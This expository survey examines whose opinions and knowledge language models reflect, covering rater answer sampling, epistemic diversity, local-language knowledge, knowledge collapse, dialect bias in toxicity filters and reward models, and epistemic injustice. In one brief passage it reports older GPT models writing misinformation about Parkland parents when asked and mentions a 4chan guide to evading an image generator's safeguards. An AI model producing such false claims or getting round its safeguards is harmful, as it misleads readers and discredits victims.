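Participants chose the default answer 61 per cent of the time in the United States, 53 per cent in Italy, 51 per cent in France, 45 per cent in Brazil and 35 per cent in India. Picking at random among four answers would have given 25 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues left these choices out because the default usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, so participants often had two answers of that kind and only one of the opposite kind. When they put the choices back, scores moved towards self-expression, but many people in every country still leaned towards survival values. Scores on the traditional dimension remained balanced.

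Whether models represent the majority therefore depends on whether one counts the answers people choose or the values they hold. Participants in the United States chose Llama's default answer most of the time, but those in India chose a different answer about two-thirds of the time. On values, the typical participant was near the middle and the models were to one side. These results are compatible because people may choose an answer for its clarity or tone instead of its values. The model also wrote the other three answers to express particular perspectives, so the default may have sounded more natural.

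"Majority viewpoint" may then be the wrong name for what models express. Their default view may be the majority's on one question or in one country and a minority's elsewhere. In Santurkar and colleagues' survey, also, every group's opinions were closer to the public's than any model's were. If training only favoured the largest share of a representative population, the default would be that population's majority view. Where it isn't, something else must have contributed, such as skewed text, unrepresentative raters or the developer's decisions about how a model should behave.

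### Answers that raters never see

To collect preferences, developers usually sample several answers from a model and ask raters to choose among them. Zhang and colleagues found that when a model wrote four answers to the same prompt independently, the set included at least one traditional answer only 15 per cent of the time and at least one survival-oriented answer 30 per cent of the time, on average across models. Raising the temperature did not reliably help, because more varied wording can still express the same values.

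Suppose 40 per cent of a population would choose a traditional answer whenever they saw one, nobody else would, and a panel of raters matches that population perfectly. If only 15 per cent of the sets of answers they are shown include a traditional one, raters will choose a traditional answer just 6 per cent of the time. In the other sets, the 40 per cent have to choose among answers they like less, and the data may record only that they preferred the shortest. Recruiting more raters or combining their choices more fairly would not change this, because the choices from those sets do not record the preference for a traditional answer.

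Sampling more answers is a slow solution. If each answer has the same chance t of being traditional, the chance that a set of n answers includes at least one is

1 − (1 − t)ⁿ

For four answers, 15 per cent corresponds to a t of about 4 per cent. At that t, reaching 60 per cent would take about 23 answers, far more than a rater could reasonably compare. But t varies between prompts, and where it is close to zero, even 23 answers would rarely include a traditional one.

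Using several models helps little if they all lean the same way. Newer models have since replaced some of the 21 models in the study, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *The One-Word Census* (2026) collected one-word answers in 96 categories from 105 models, including GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. In 28 categories, a single word made up at least 80 per cent of the answers. This is evidence that recent models still make similar choices, although a shared favourite word does not imply shared values.

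### Asking for different answers

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to have one model write all four answers together and to tell it that they should "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The result is, in effect, a coverage sample of answers instead of people. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15 to 60 per cent, and the share with a survival-oriented answer from 30 to 53 per cent. The instruction did not mention either kind of value, so the models could already write such answers but seldom did so by default.

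To see how this affects tuning, the researchers used three sets of answers to PRISM's prompts. Llama-3.3-70B wrote one set independently and another with the diversity instruction. The third was PRISM's original set, from 21 models. GPT-4o played a rater who always chose the answer that best expressed one particular value. The researchers then tuned Llama models on these choices and had GPT-4o compare the tuned models' answers with the original model's.

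The table shows how often GPT-4o judged that the 70-billion-parameter model expressed the value better after direct preference optimisation. A score of 50 per cent means no change.

| Value the simulated rater preferred | One model, independent answers | 21 models, independent answers | One model, deliberately different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Secular-rational | 51.0% | 51.9% | 64.0% |
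| Survival | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |
| Self-expression | 59.0% | 61.5% | 87.1% |

A rater who always chose the most traditional of several independent answers had almost no effect on the model. Deliberately different answers from one model worked much better than independent answers from 21 models. They also helped with values that models already favoured, since a rater can only express a preference when the answers differ.

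Zhang and colleagues tried four ways of adapting two sizes of Llama to each of the four values. Deliberately different answers worked best in 31 of the 32 cases. The exception was the smaller model when given examples of survival-oriented choices in its prompt instead of further training.

These results show that the choice of answers limits what tuning can learn, but not that people with traditional values would prefer the tuned models. The same judge chose the training answers and scored the results, and it matched the researchers' labels only 86 per cent of the time on the traditional dimension and 78 per cent on the other. The researchers acknowledge that two dimensions cannot cover everything people disagree about, and that the method may work less well for other values.

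Giving raters better answers to choose from leaves open how a developer should use their choices. Even if the data include traditional answers, a minority that prefers them can lose most of its influence when tuning amplifies the majority's preference.

### Collecting real preferences

Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the same five countries. In the first round of each conversation, raters saw three deliberately different answers and one default. For each of 2,582 prompts, at least ten people rated the same answers, so other researchers can study how raters disagree.

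Recruiting representative raters proved harder than varying the answers. The researchers wanted the raters to match each country's users of generative AI, but 69 per cent of the raters in India were men, and 77 per cent of those in the United States had finished college. Many people over 55 needed help by video call to use the software. The instructions were in English, so all raters had to know some. The researchers then recruited a second round of raters and selected balanced subsets, with 2,215 people in all, which corrected much of the imbalance in age, gender and ethnicity, but not in education.

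Having a model write the different answers has limits. Two-fifths of the sets still had no traditional answer, and a model may caricature a view that was rare in its training data. *CommunityBench* (2026), a test of how well models match online communities, takes its options from Reddit comments instead. It selects comments that differ in popularity and emotional tone, and rejects any that are too similar. This avoids relying on a model to represent what people think, but it includes only the views of people who post on Reddit.

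Raters can also write the answer they want. Before their main survey, Zhang and colleagues ran a smaller study with about 200 people in each country, who could describe a better answer when none of the options suited them. Writing takes longer than choosing, but it lets raters ask for something that neither the developer nor the model had included.

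## Whose facts models repeat

A model can favour a majority through the facts it includes, even when it expresses no opinion. An answer about the Indian Rebellion of 1857 must leave out most of what people have written about it, and what remains may come mainly from English-language accounts. Opinion surveys do not detect this, so researchers have begun to count the claims models make.

### Counting distinct claims

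Epistemic diversity is the variety of claims about the world in a set of answers. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) measured it in four steps.

1. They gave each model 200 differently worded requests about a topic, such as a request for an essay on it.
2. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B split the answers into single claims.
3. Software grouped the claims that mean the same thing. Two claims matched only if each implied the other.
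4. The researchers calculated a score from the share of claims in each group.

The third step matters because software that compares wording can't always distinguish a claim from its opposite. One such tool gave a similarity score of 0.94 out of 1 to "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and the same sentence with "not" added.

The score is Hill–Shannon diversity, which ecologists use to compare the variety of species in different places:

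diversity = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of claims in group i. The expression in brackets is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the claims are spread. The score is the number of equally common claims that would be just as varied.

| Shares of ten distinct claims | Score |
|---|---|
| 10% each | 10 |
| One at 55%, nine at 5% each | 5.3 |
| One at 91%, nine at 1% each | 1.6 |

The score does not depend on who makes each claim. Suppose 80 per cent of people give one account of an event and 20 per cent give another. A model that reproduces this split scores 1.65, one that always gives the majority's account scores 1, and one that gives each account half the time scores 2. A higher score means that common claims dominate less, not that the model matches the population more closely. False claims also count, so a model can raise its score by making things up.

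The more varied a source is, the more of its rare claims a sample misses, which would make the source look less varied than it is. Wright and colleagues therefore estimated how complete each sample was, mainly from the share of claims that appeared only once. If 100 claims out of 1,000 appear once, the sample covers about 90 per cent of what the model tends to say. They then discarded claims at random from the more complete samples until all were equally complete.

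### Model generations, retrieval and size

Wright and colleagues tested 27 models released between late 2022 and August 2025, from OpenAI and from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The tests covered 155 topics, of which 30 were general, such as censorship, and 125 were people and events associated with 12 countries. The models produced 1.7 million answers containing 70 million claims. For comparison, the researchers also extracted claims from the top 40 Google results for each topic.

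Newer models generally made more diverse claims than older ones in every family except Qwen, but every model scored below the search results. OpenAI's GPT-5 came closest, with an average diversity score of 2,621. The search results scored 3,110, which is 18.7 per cent higher. The true gap is probably larger, because the sample of search results was less complete than the models' samples.

These scores describe the claims that many people would see collectively. Someone who opens a single search result or asks a model one question sees only a few of them.

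Retrieval, also called retrieval-augmented generation, narrowed the gap. In this technique, software finds relevant text and gives it to the model along with the user's question. Here the text came from the top 20 search results.

| Source of claims | Estimated average score |
|---|---|
| Models without retrieval | 940 |
| The same models with retrieval | 1,596 |
| Search results | 3,111 |

Larger models gave less diverse answers than smaller ones. Models with up to 8 billion parameters scored an estimated 219 points higher on diversity than medium-sized models, and those with at least 27 billion scored an estimated 186 points lower. (OpenAI doesn't disclose the size of GPT-5.) Wright and colleagues suggest that larger models memorise more, so their answers vary less. Some of the smaller models' extra claims may also be mistakes. Gu and colleagues found that larger models can learn rarer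 facts, so a large model might have learned more of what a minority knows but produce less of it by default.

Tuning after pretraining can also narrow what models say. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, asked eight families of open models for one-sentence solutions to climate change. The odds that a large tuned model mentioned renewable energy were about 45 times those for a smaller model that had only been pretrained. An increase that large would, for example, take a topic from 10 to 83 per cent of answers. Alternative economic systems, social and political approaches, and nuclear energy all became rarer after tuning. In answers about poverty and homelessness, tuning made universal basic income more common and reform of landlords' practices less common.

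Missing data cannot fully explain these losses, because the models' answers included the rarer topics before tuning. The prompts exaggerate the effect somewhat, since they ask for the "best" solution in one sentence, which invites a narrow answer. Wright and colleagues found that diversity rose across successive generations of tuned models, while Peter and colleagues compared models before and after tuning. Both results can hold if tuning narrows every generation but each starts from a wider range than the last.

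### English and local knowledge

Retrieval raised the score most for general topics and for those about the United States, India, Russia, France and China. The gains tended to be larger where the search results were more diverse (a correlation of 0.73). Wright and colleagues ran their searches from the United States, so a search from Ethiopia might have found more variety on Ethiopian topics.

For eight countries other than the United States, the study also compared the models' claims on each topic with two Wikipedia articles, one in English and one in a local language, and calculated the diversity of the claims that matched each article. The models reflected the English article significantly more than the local one in five countries, and the reverse was true in none. Part of the difference may arise because many English articles are longer and so contain more claims to match.

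The prompts were also in English, which may have favoured what English speakers write. Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *INCLUDE-2.0*, using over 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages from 86 countries. Most came from local exams, and each had an English translation. The researchers separated widely documented facts about a place, such as major historical events, from facts found mainly in local sources, such as the names of traditional instruments. The table gives the average accuracy of four commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Guessing would score 25 per cent.

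| Kind of fact | Asked in the local language | Asked in English |
|---|---|---|
| Widely documented | 83.8% | 81.7% |
| Mainly in local sources | 69.3% | 60.8% |

These models therefore lose more accuracy on local facts than on well-known ones when asked in English. This is consistent with Gaber and colleagues' finding that models share little knowledge between languages, though poor translations may also contribute. But most of the 20 open-weight models in the study, whose weights anyone can download, did better on regional facts in English. Since 24 of Wright and colleagues' 27 models were open-weight, asking in local languages might not have revealed more local knowledge.

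Even in the local language, the commercial models were 14.5 percentage points less accurate on local facts. That figure depends on which questions GPT-5.5 classified as local. Its labels matched those of human annotators 76 per cent of the time, and it may have been more likely to label facts as local when it did not recognise them.

Romanou and colleagues also looked for regional questions on which the models as a whole did no better than guessing in either language. These made up 13.6 per cent of all regional questions, but over 30 per cent in a few countries. Among countries with many questions, the shares were highest in Ghana and Nigeria. Most of the models were small open ones, so a leading model may know some of these facts. Faulty questions could also produce chance-level scores.

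An overall score can hide such gaps, just as average error does. *ListQA* (2026), which tests models by having them list facts, found that every model family performed worst on African and Asian content. But North American content makes up 78 per cent of the test, so those failures hardly affect a model's overall score.

### What results for countries can show about groups

These studies compare countries and languages, which are poor substitutes for demographic groups. An article in a country's main language may leave out what its ethnic minorities know, and knowing that a topic concerns a minority does not show which claims came from its members. The comparison with Wikipedia also can't distinguish a group that shares a country and language with the majority, such as Black Americans.

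Wright and colleagues chose only topics with a reasonably developed article on English Wikipedia. This leaves out obscure subjects, where a small group's knowledge is probably most at risk. Their country-level results may therefore understate the problem.

*CARTE* (2026), a set of questions about France, shows that gaps also exist within one country. Models answered more accurately about the capital region and the country as a whole than about other regions, and ranking the regions by accuracy gave much the same order across three model families. French-specific models were not clearly better on regional vocabulary than multilingual models of the same size.

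This evidence does not isolate the effect of proportional data. The missing local facts are mainly evidence of skewed web text and knowledge that was never written down, although rare facts can also be hard to learn from a proportional collection.

### How rare claims could become rarer

Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, warned that widespread reliance on AI could gradually narrow the information available to people, along with their sense of what is worth looking for. The process could work like this:

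1. Few people write about a certain claim, so it is rare in the training text.
2. The model gives it even less often, because its answers favour what is common.
3. People ask the model because it is quicker than reading books or searching archives. They seldom see the claim, and may assume that it is unimportant.
4. They write new text based on what they have read, or publish the model's answers directly.
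5. Developers train the next model on this text, and the claim becomes rarer still.

Suppose a fifth of the text on a subject makes one claim and the rest makes a rival claim. If each model generates text at a temperature of 0.5, as in the tipping example, the odds of the rarer claim are squared each time a new model trains on the previous model's text. The table shows how common the rarer claim would be in the training text.

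| Source of new training text | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model only | 20% | 5.9% | 0.4% | 0.002% |
| Half model, half people | 20% | 12.9% | 11.1% | 10.8% |

In the second row, the claim levels off because people keep making it as often as before. If people start to rely on the model, the half of the text they write will narrow too.

Rare claims can also disappear by chance, even if models do not favour common ones. A random sample of texts can miss one completely, just as a random pool of raters can miss a small group. A model trained only on that sample has nothing to learn the claim from, and neither do models trained on its output.

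Peterson simulated how people might respond. In each round, 25 people could pay for a sample from the full range of knowledge, pay less for an AI sample that left out the extremes, or do neither. With no discount on AI, the public's picture of the world ended up 0.09 from the truth, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap. The distance rose to 0.22 with a 20 per cent discount and to 0.40 with a 50 per cent discount.

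These figures rest on the severe assumption that AI samples leave out more than two-fifths of the full range. When the samples left out only the rarest knowledge, the effect was minimal. People could also limit the damage by noticing quickly that rare knowledge had become more valuable. The narrowing grew worse over time only when new generations assumed that the range they inherited was complete.

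### Training on model-written text

Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, trained a simple model on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and another on Melville's *Moby-Dick*. The models predicted each word from the two before it. Each new generation trained on text generated by the previous one, sometimes mixed with fresh text from the book. The table shows how many of the rarer words in the original training text remained after 12 generations.

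| Training text | Darwin | Melville |
|---|---|---|
| Previous model's output only | 20% | 18% |
| 10% fresh text | 49% | 47% |
| 50% fresh text | 86% | 87% |
| All earlier text kept | 100% | 100% |
| Model output filtered to resemble a reference sample | 2% | 1% |

The last row suggests that a quality filter could speed up the loss. Discarding half the output at random made no difference, but favouring text that resembled the reference sample removed nearly all the rare words.

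Losing words is different from losing claims, and these models are far simpler than a chatbot. When Le repeated the experiment with a small pretrained language model, 59 per cent of rare words survived ten generations without fresh text. Each generation restarted from the same pretrained model, which probably helped to preserve the rare words. Developers can also avoid this kind of collapse by keeping their older text.

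Old text doesn't cover new events, though, so someone has to write about them. Le argues that people who can ask a model have less reason to find things out for themselves. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, make a similar argument with an economic model. In it, people who work something out also add a little to what everyone knows. If AI gives accurate enough advice and people readily cut back their own effort, shared knowledge can eventually vanish.

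*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that nobody has measured how readily people cut back, and that the model assumes AI cannot add to general knowledge. It also cites a 25 per cent decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. The second objection has less force for local knowledge, because an AI system may be able to work out a new proof but cannot deduce what people in a village call a plant.

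### Whether more models would help

In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) tested whether several models would resist collapse better than one. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text at random among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model. Each copy trained on its share and then wrote new text. The researchers pooled and shuffled this text, divided it equally among the copies, and repeated the process for ten rounds.

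They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. A single model did best at first because it had the most data, but it deteriorated quickly. Over all ten rounds, four models had the best average. Sixteen models started poorly and improved. When the models were larger and had more text, sixteen did best overall. Replacing a tenth of the model-written text with real text reduced but did not remove the advantage of having many models.

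The copies differed only in which random part of Wikipedia they had trained on, so the experiment did not test models built by or for different communities. Some of the benefit also came from training each copy on less text once the quality of the text had fallen. Perplexity is an average over the whole test text, so it could improve while rare claims disappeared.

### When models retrieve their own writing

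Retrieval increases diversity only while the pages it finds are diverse. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) had models answer questions using web pages, turned some of the answers into articles, and gave these articles to the same models as sources. In 79.6 per cent of 1,528 simulations, the models ended up giving essentially the same answer every time. Even one such article could start this convergence, because the models cited their own writing disproportionately, including after the researchers controlled for its quality.

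For example, GPT-5.2 at first named a varied set of people when asked for the best streamers on Twitch, a live video site. After five rounds of the simulation, every answer named the same ones. The streamers who had been in every answer at the start were still there. One who had appeared in half the answers was now in all of them, while another popular one no longer appeared. Repeating the simulation left a different set of streamers. This kind of collapse therefore tends to preserve the most common answers but can eliminate fairly popular ones by chance.

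Druck and Smith, who work at a marketing firm, added no new human writing during the simulations. People continue to publish on the real web, which would probably slow or prevent the collapse.

### The observed rise and the predicted collapse

The rise in diversity between 2022 and 2025 contradicts a simple version of the prediction, in which each new model makes a narrower range of claims than the last. But Peterson is concerned with what people can find and think worth finding. If people ask a model instead of searching the web, they may collectively encounter fewer claims even as models improve. Someone who would otherwise have read only the first search result could encounter more, since a model with retrieval may draw on several pages.

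In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) analysed a year of conversations between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT, focusing on what users wrote about morality, politics and religion. On their main measure, the ideas in messages to GPT-4 became less diverse over the year, while those in messages to GPT-3.5 became more diverse.

The trend turned downwards after each of three model updates. To check whether this was just a change in who was using the service, Qiu and colleagues followed the most active users individually. All six measures pointed to lower diversity after updates, but only two results were statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary. People may also have begun to use the chatbot for different tasks, which could change what they type without changing what they know.

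## What people outside the majority lose

When people's knowledge and opinions carry little weight in an AI system, the system may work less well for them, and it may lead others to give what they say less credit than it deserves.

### Poor service behind a good average

Suppose a system is right 95 per cent of the time for nine-tenths of its users and 60 per cent of the time for the rest. Its average accuracy is

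0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5 per cent

The smaller group gets wrong answers eight times as often as the larger group, even though the average looks respectable. The average also gives a developer little reason to help the smaller group, because raising the larger group's accuracy by one point improves the average as much as raising the smaller group's by nine.

Measuring accuracy separately for each group would reveal this gap, but it can miss others, because every mistake counts equally and the labels are assumed to be correct.

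### Toxicity filters and African American English

For *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues trained a classifier on about 25,000 tweets that crowdworkers had labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its words.

| | African American English | English associated with White Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
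| Non-offensive tweets classified as offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Offensive or hateful tweets classified as neither | 1.1% | 7.9% |

The classifier was more accurate on African American English, yet it wrongly flagged almost half of the non-offensive tweets in that dialect. This can happen when most of a group's tweets are labelled offensive. If 900 of 1,000 tweets are labelled offensive, a classifier that gets 98 per cent of those right and wrongly flags 46 of the other 100 is still 93.6 per cent accurate.

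The labels were part of the problem. Sap and colleagues showed new raters tweets in African American English and asked whether each could offend anyone. They said yes 42.5 per cent of the time when they saw only the text, 33.1 per cent when they also saw the likely dialect, and 30.1 per cent when they were told to consider the author's likely race. Some raters may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

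Three-quarters of the raters in this experiment were White. A panel that matched the US population would be somewhat less White, but most of its members still would not speak the dialect, so using one would probably remove only part of the bias.

*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found the same kind of bias in classifiers trained on each of five datasets. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) presented an early fix, which was to train a classifier to detect toxicity while relying less on signs of dialect. This substantially reduced wrongful flags with little effect on the classifier's ability to detect hate speech.

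Sap and colleagues also tested Perspective, a widely used toxicity scorer from Jigsaw, part of Google's parent company. It gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6 per cent. "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same in African American English, scored 95 per cent. Perspective will close on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

General-purpose language models can do the same job, but they show a similar bias. In early 2026, *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models on pairs of texts with the same content in two dialects. Eighteen models called the African American English version toxic more often, and the average gap across all 19 was 9.1 percentage points. The models tested included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and developers have since released newer ones.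 The toxicity test used only 20 pairs of constructed messages, so the gap for ordinary posts could be quite different.

Törnberg's results also show how a check for bias can miss it. On average, the models rated people with names associated with Black Americans 3.1 points more hireable than those with names associated with White Americans. But they rated people who wrote in African American English 30.5 points less hireable than those who wrote the same thing in standard English. A developer who tested only names might conclude that the models favoured Black applicants.

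### Abuse that filters miss

Filters can also fail a group by missing abuse aimed at its members. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested how well five openly available moderation systems distinguished harmful messages from similar-looking harmless ones. The systems did worse than native speakers in 51 of 55 combinations of system and language. For one system, the language with the most wrongful flags was also the one with the most missed harm. Two of the researchers work for a company that sells online-safety tools.

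More capable systems did better in nine of the eleven languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Roman letters, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages widened.

Counting only wrongful flags can make the worst service look the fairest. A filter that can't process a language, and so flags nothing in it, never removes a harmless post, but it also doesn't protect the language's speakers from harmful ones. Sabadin and colleagues also warn that random error exaggerates the gap between the best- and worst-served languages. Even if a system served eleven languages equally well, small tests would make some look better served than others.

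*Lost in Moderation* (2025) found that five commercial services in 2024 wrongly flagged harmless text and missed hateful text, in this case text about groups rather than by their members. On one partly machine-written dataset, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 of those 200. On the same dataset, Perspective wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of harmless statements but missed 75.4 per cent of hateful ones.

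When moderation systems miss abuse, the consequences can be serious. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2023 Amnesty International report that found Meta's moderation systems failed to respond properly to content targeting the Tigrayan community during the conflict in northern Ethiopia.

### Inequality between people's preferences

A model that learns preferences can predict some people's choices much better than others'. Gowaikar, Mushkani and colleagues (2024), in *From Efficiency to Equity*, proposed measuring this with tools that economists use for income inequality, replacing each person's income with the model's error for that person. The Gini coefficient becomes

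G = Σ |Eᵤ − Eᵥ| / (2n²Ē)

where Eᵤ and Eᵥ are the errors for persons u and v, the sum covers every ordered pair of people, n is the number of people and Ē is the average error. It is 0 when the errors are equal. The Kuznets ratio divides the total error for the worst-served people, such as the worst-served fifth, by the total for an equal number of the best-served. The Atkinson index has a setting that controls which end of the range counts most.

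In the example with accuracies of 95 and 60 per cent, the Gini coefficient for error is 0.37 and the Kuznets ratio for fifths is 4.5. The Gini coefficient for accuracy would be 0.03, so figures from different studies may not be comparable. All these measures would show perfect equality if everyone's accuracy fell to 60 per cent, although nobody would be better off.

Gowaikar and colleagues tried the measures on two tasks. In one, 22 people in Montreal, chosen to include under-represented groups, compared street photographs on qualities such as how inviting a place looked. The model was right only about half the time, and it was about 1.4 times as accurate for the best-served fifth of people as for the worst-served fifth.

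In one experiment, a model predicted how 1,000 people with varied tastes had rated 100 jokes. Its error was almost five times as high for the worst-served fifth of people as for the best-served fifth. The model gave each joke a single score for everyone, which can't suit people who disagree. Differences in how much data people supplied did not cause the inequality, since everyone had rated all the jokes. The inequality rose as training reduced the average error.

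Another way of scaling the ratings reduced the Kuznets ratio from 4.8 to 2.8, but the average error more than tripled. Some of the increase in error may come from the change of scale.

These results concern individuals, and someone with an unusual sense of humour does not necessarily belong to a disadvantaged group. Neither task involved chatbot answers. Gowaikar and colleagues could not apply their measures to several well-known preference datasets because the datasets do not record who made each choice.

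Later tests examined systems more like chatbots. *PAFO* (2026) studied reward models that adapt to individual users and found that they still predicted preferences less accurately for people with uncommon tastes. A new training method improved accuracy for this minority without reducing it for the majority, so helping a minority need not hurt the majority, at least if the model has information about the user.

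In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on prompts and answers that software had converted into African American English. Accuracy fell by an average of four percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. In one case, a user asked for their partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model scored a refusal above an answer that gave a PIN when the text was in mainstream English, but the order reversed after the conversion.

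All 17 models also gave higher scores to answers in mainstream English than to the same answers converted to African American English. But when the models scored 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated, nine scored the African American English version higher, six scored the mainstream version higher, and two showed no clear difference. The lower scores in the first test may therefore be partly due to awkward conversion. However, the second test is less like normal use, because the models scored each text without a prompt.

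Many users may want a reply in the dialect they used. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six language models tended to continue text in standard English even when the user had written in African American English. The paper cites research in which Black users found such corrections hurtful and wanted to choose when a model used the dialect.

A model can be less accurate for some raters without being unfair to them, because some raters contradict themselves and no model can predict choices that vary at random. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that demographics did not predict how inconsistent raters were in two datasets. Inconsistency is therefore more likely to explain gaps between individuals than gaps between demographic groups.

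### Testimonial and hermeneutical injustice

In 2007 the philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced the term "epistemic injustice" for a wrong done to someone in their capacity as a knower, and she distinguished two forms of it.

Testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice leads a listener to believe someone less. *Equity Bias* (Lockwood, 2026) gives the example of a court that considers a low-paid labourer a less reliable witness than a professor in a suit. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) describes how officials in Flint, Michigan, dismissed residents who complained of discoloured tap water that smelled of sewage. Researchers later found alarming levels of lead. The officials also had reputations to protect, so prejudice may not be the only reason they dismissed the complaints.

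Hermeneutical injustice occurs when a society lacks the concepts someone needs to understand or explain an experience. In the 1960s, women who faced sexual harassment at work had no common name for it, which made their complaints easier to dismiss. Ramsoomair (2025) explains in *Pressing Matters* that such gaps mostly affect groups excluded from creating shared concepts.

### How Kay and colleagues apply the idea to generative AI

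Kay and colleagues describe four forms of epistemic injustice involving generative AI.

In amplified testimonial injustice, a model repeats prejudiced claims from its training data, and people trust the model over those it discredits. A 2023 test by NewsGuard, an organisation that tracks misinformation, has been cited as an example. Its staff asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write text based on 100 false stories, including one that grieving parents of children killed in the Parkland school shooting were paid actors. GPT-3.5 complied with 80 requests, and GPT-4 with all 100. The test shows that these older models would write such claims on request, but not that they would do so without being asked or that readers would believe them.

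Manipulative testimonial injustice is deliberate, and the prejudice clearly comes from people. A guide on the forum 4chan, for example, explained how to get around an image generator's safeguards to make racist propaganda. Kay and colleagues also include false claims that real evidence is AI-generated, such as a US congressional candidate's assertion that the video of George Floyd's murder was a deepfake.

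Generative hermeneutical ignorance occurs when a model misrepresents people because it lacks an adequate understanding of their experience. For example, the image generator Midjourney produced imaginary historical group selfies in which Native Americans and Japanese warriors smiled broadly like modern Americans. The pictures came from a single slideshow, so they illustrate the problem but do not show how common it is.

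Hermeneutical access injustice occurs when a system gives people unequal access to information because of their identity. In one study, GPT-3.5 gave a lower death toll for an airstrike on alleged Kurdish fighters when asked in Turkish than in Kurmanji, a Kurdish language. It also gave lower death tolls for Israeli airstrikes when asked in Hebrew than in Arabic.

The differences are measurable, but who suffers the injustice is less clear, because speakers of Turkish and Hebrew received the lower figures. Kay and colleagues argue that playing down deaths undermines the credibility of people who criticise the attacks. If they are right, this example seems closer to testimonial injustice than to a lack of shared concepts.

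### Whether a system without prejudice can commit testimonial injustice

Fricker's definition of testimonial injustice requires prejudice, but a language model may have no attitudes towards anyone. Lockwood nevertheless holds that AI systems commit both forms of injustice, and cites recruitment software that ranked minority candidates below equally qualified ones. On this view, the effect on people matters more than any state of mind. But if every unequal effect counts as injustice, the concept no longer distinguishes disbelieving someone from serving them badly. Lockwood also cites diagnostic tools that missed liver disease in women twice as often as in men, but those tools may simply have had too little data about women.

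Kay and colleagues argue more narrowly that a model can be an "unwitting perpetrator" because its training data contain other people's prejudices. The injustice occurs when people give the model more credibility than the person it discredits. This account requires evidence that people trust the model more, but it doesn't assume that the model has attitudes.

Alternatively, the developer may be responsible. Kay and colleagues warn that developers may fail to correct misrepresentations even after seeing evidence of them. Such a failure may be only negligence, but it becomes testimonial injustice if the developer dismisses complaints because of who is making them.

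Researchers can distinguish these cases from a simple loss of information by keeping a claim the same and changing only the signs of who is making it. If a model then rates the claim as less credible, it is acting much like a prejudiced listener. Törnberg's experiment comes close to this test. In it, 16 of the 19 models rated writers of African American English as less intelligent than writers of the same text in standard English, but the experiment did not test whether the models also rated the writers' claims as less credible.

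If a model omits a claim only because few texts contain it, the speaker's identity makes no difference, and the immediate result is a loss of information. The omission may still result from an injustice, for example if the claim is rare because publishers refused to print a group's accounts.

Hermeneutical injustice is easier to extend to AI because it arises from a missing concept and does not require a prejudiced listener. Ramsoomair argues that models cannot detect such gaps, since they learn from existing text and have no lived experience. This is plausible, but Ramsoomair does not test it. A model may also be able to explain a concept, such as misogynoir, but rarely use it unless a user asks. Such a model could help someone name their experience, and Kay and colleagues suggest using generative AI to create and share such concepts.

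### Perspectival homogenization

A developer can weaken a group's influence without disbelieving anyone. Fazelpour and Fleisher call this perspectival homogenization, the unjustified loss of relevant disagreement during a single system's development. It can happen without anyone intending it.

Deleting disagreement about labels can be seen as a fault in the process, even if the system happens to give the right answer. Disagreement is evidence of how much confidence a label deserves, and without it, later users may trust the label too much. Focusing on the process also makes the fault easier to fix, because the team that builds a dataset can change how it handles disagreement without knowing every product that will use the data.

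Many systems making the same mistakes is a separate problem. Suppose five platforms each wrongly reject a fifth of harmless posts. If their mistakes are independent, all five will reject about one harmless post in 3,000. If they use the same filter, all five will reject one in five, and its author will have nowhere to publish it. This can happen even if the filter's developer carefully considered every disagreement.

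### Harms without measurements

Researchers have measured wrongful flags, missed abuse, unequal accuracy and lower ratings for a dialect. Most of these measurements come from tests of system outputs, so they do not show how many people lost a job or had a post removed. Fazelpour and Fleisher cite studies in which models improved when developers preserved disagreement, but their claim that homogenization is harmful in general rests mainly on philosophical argument.

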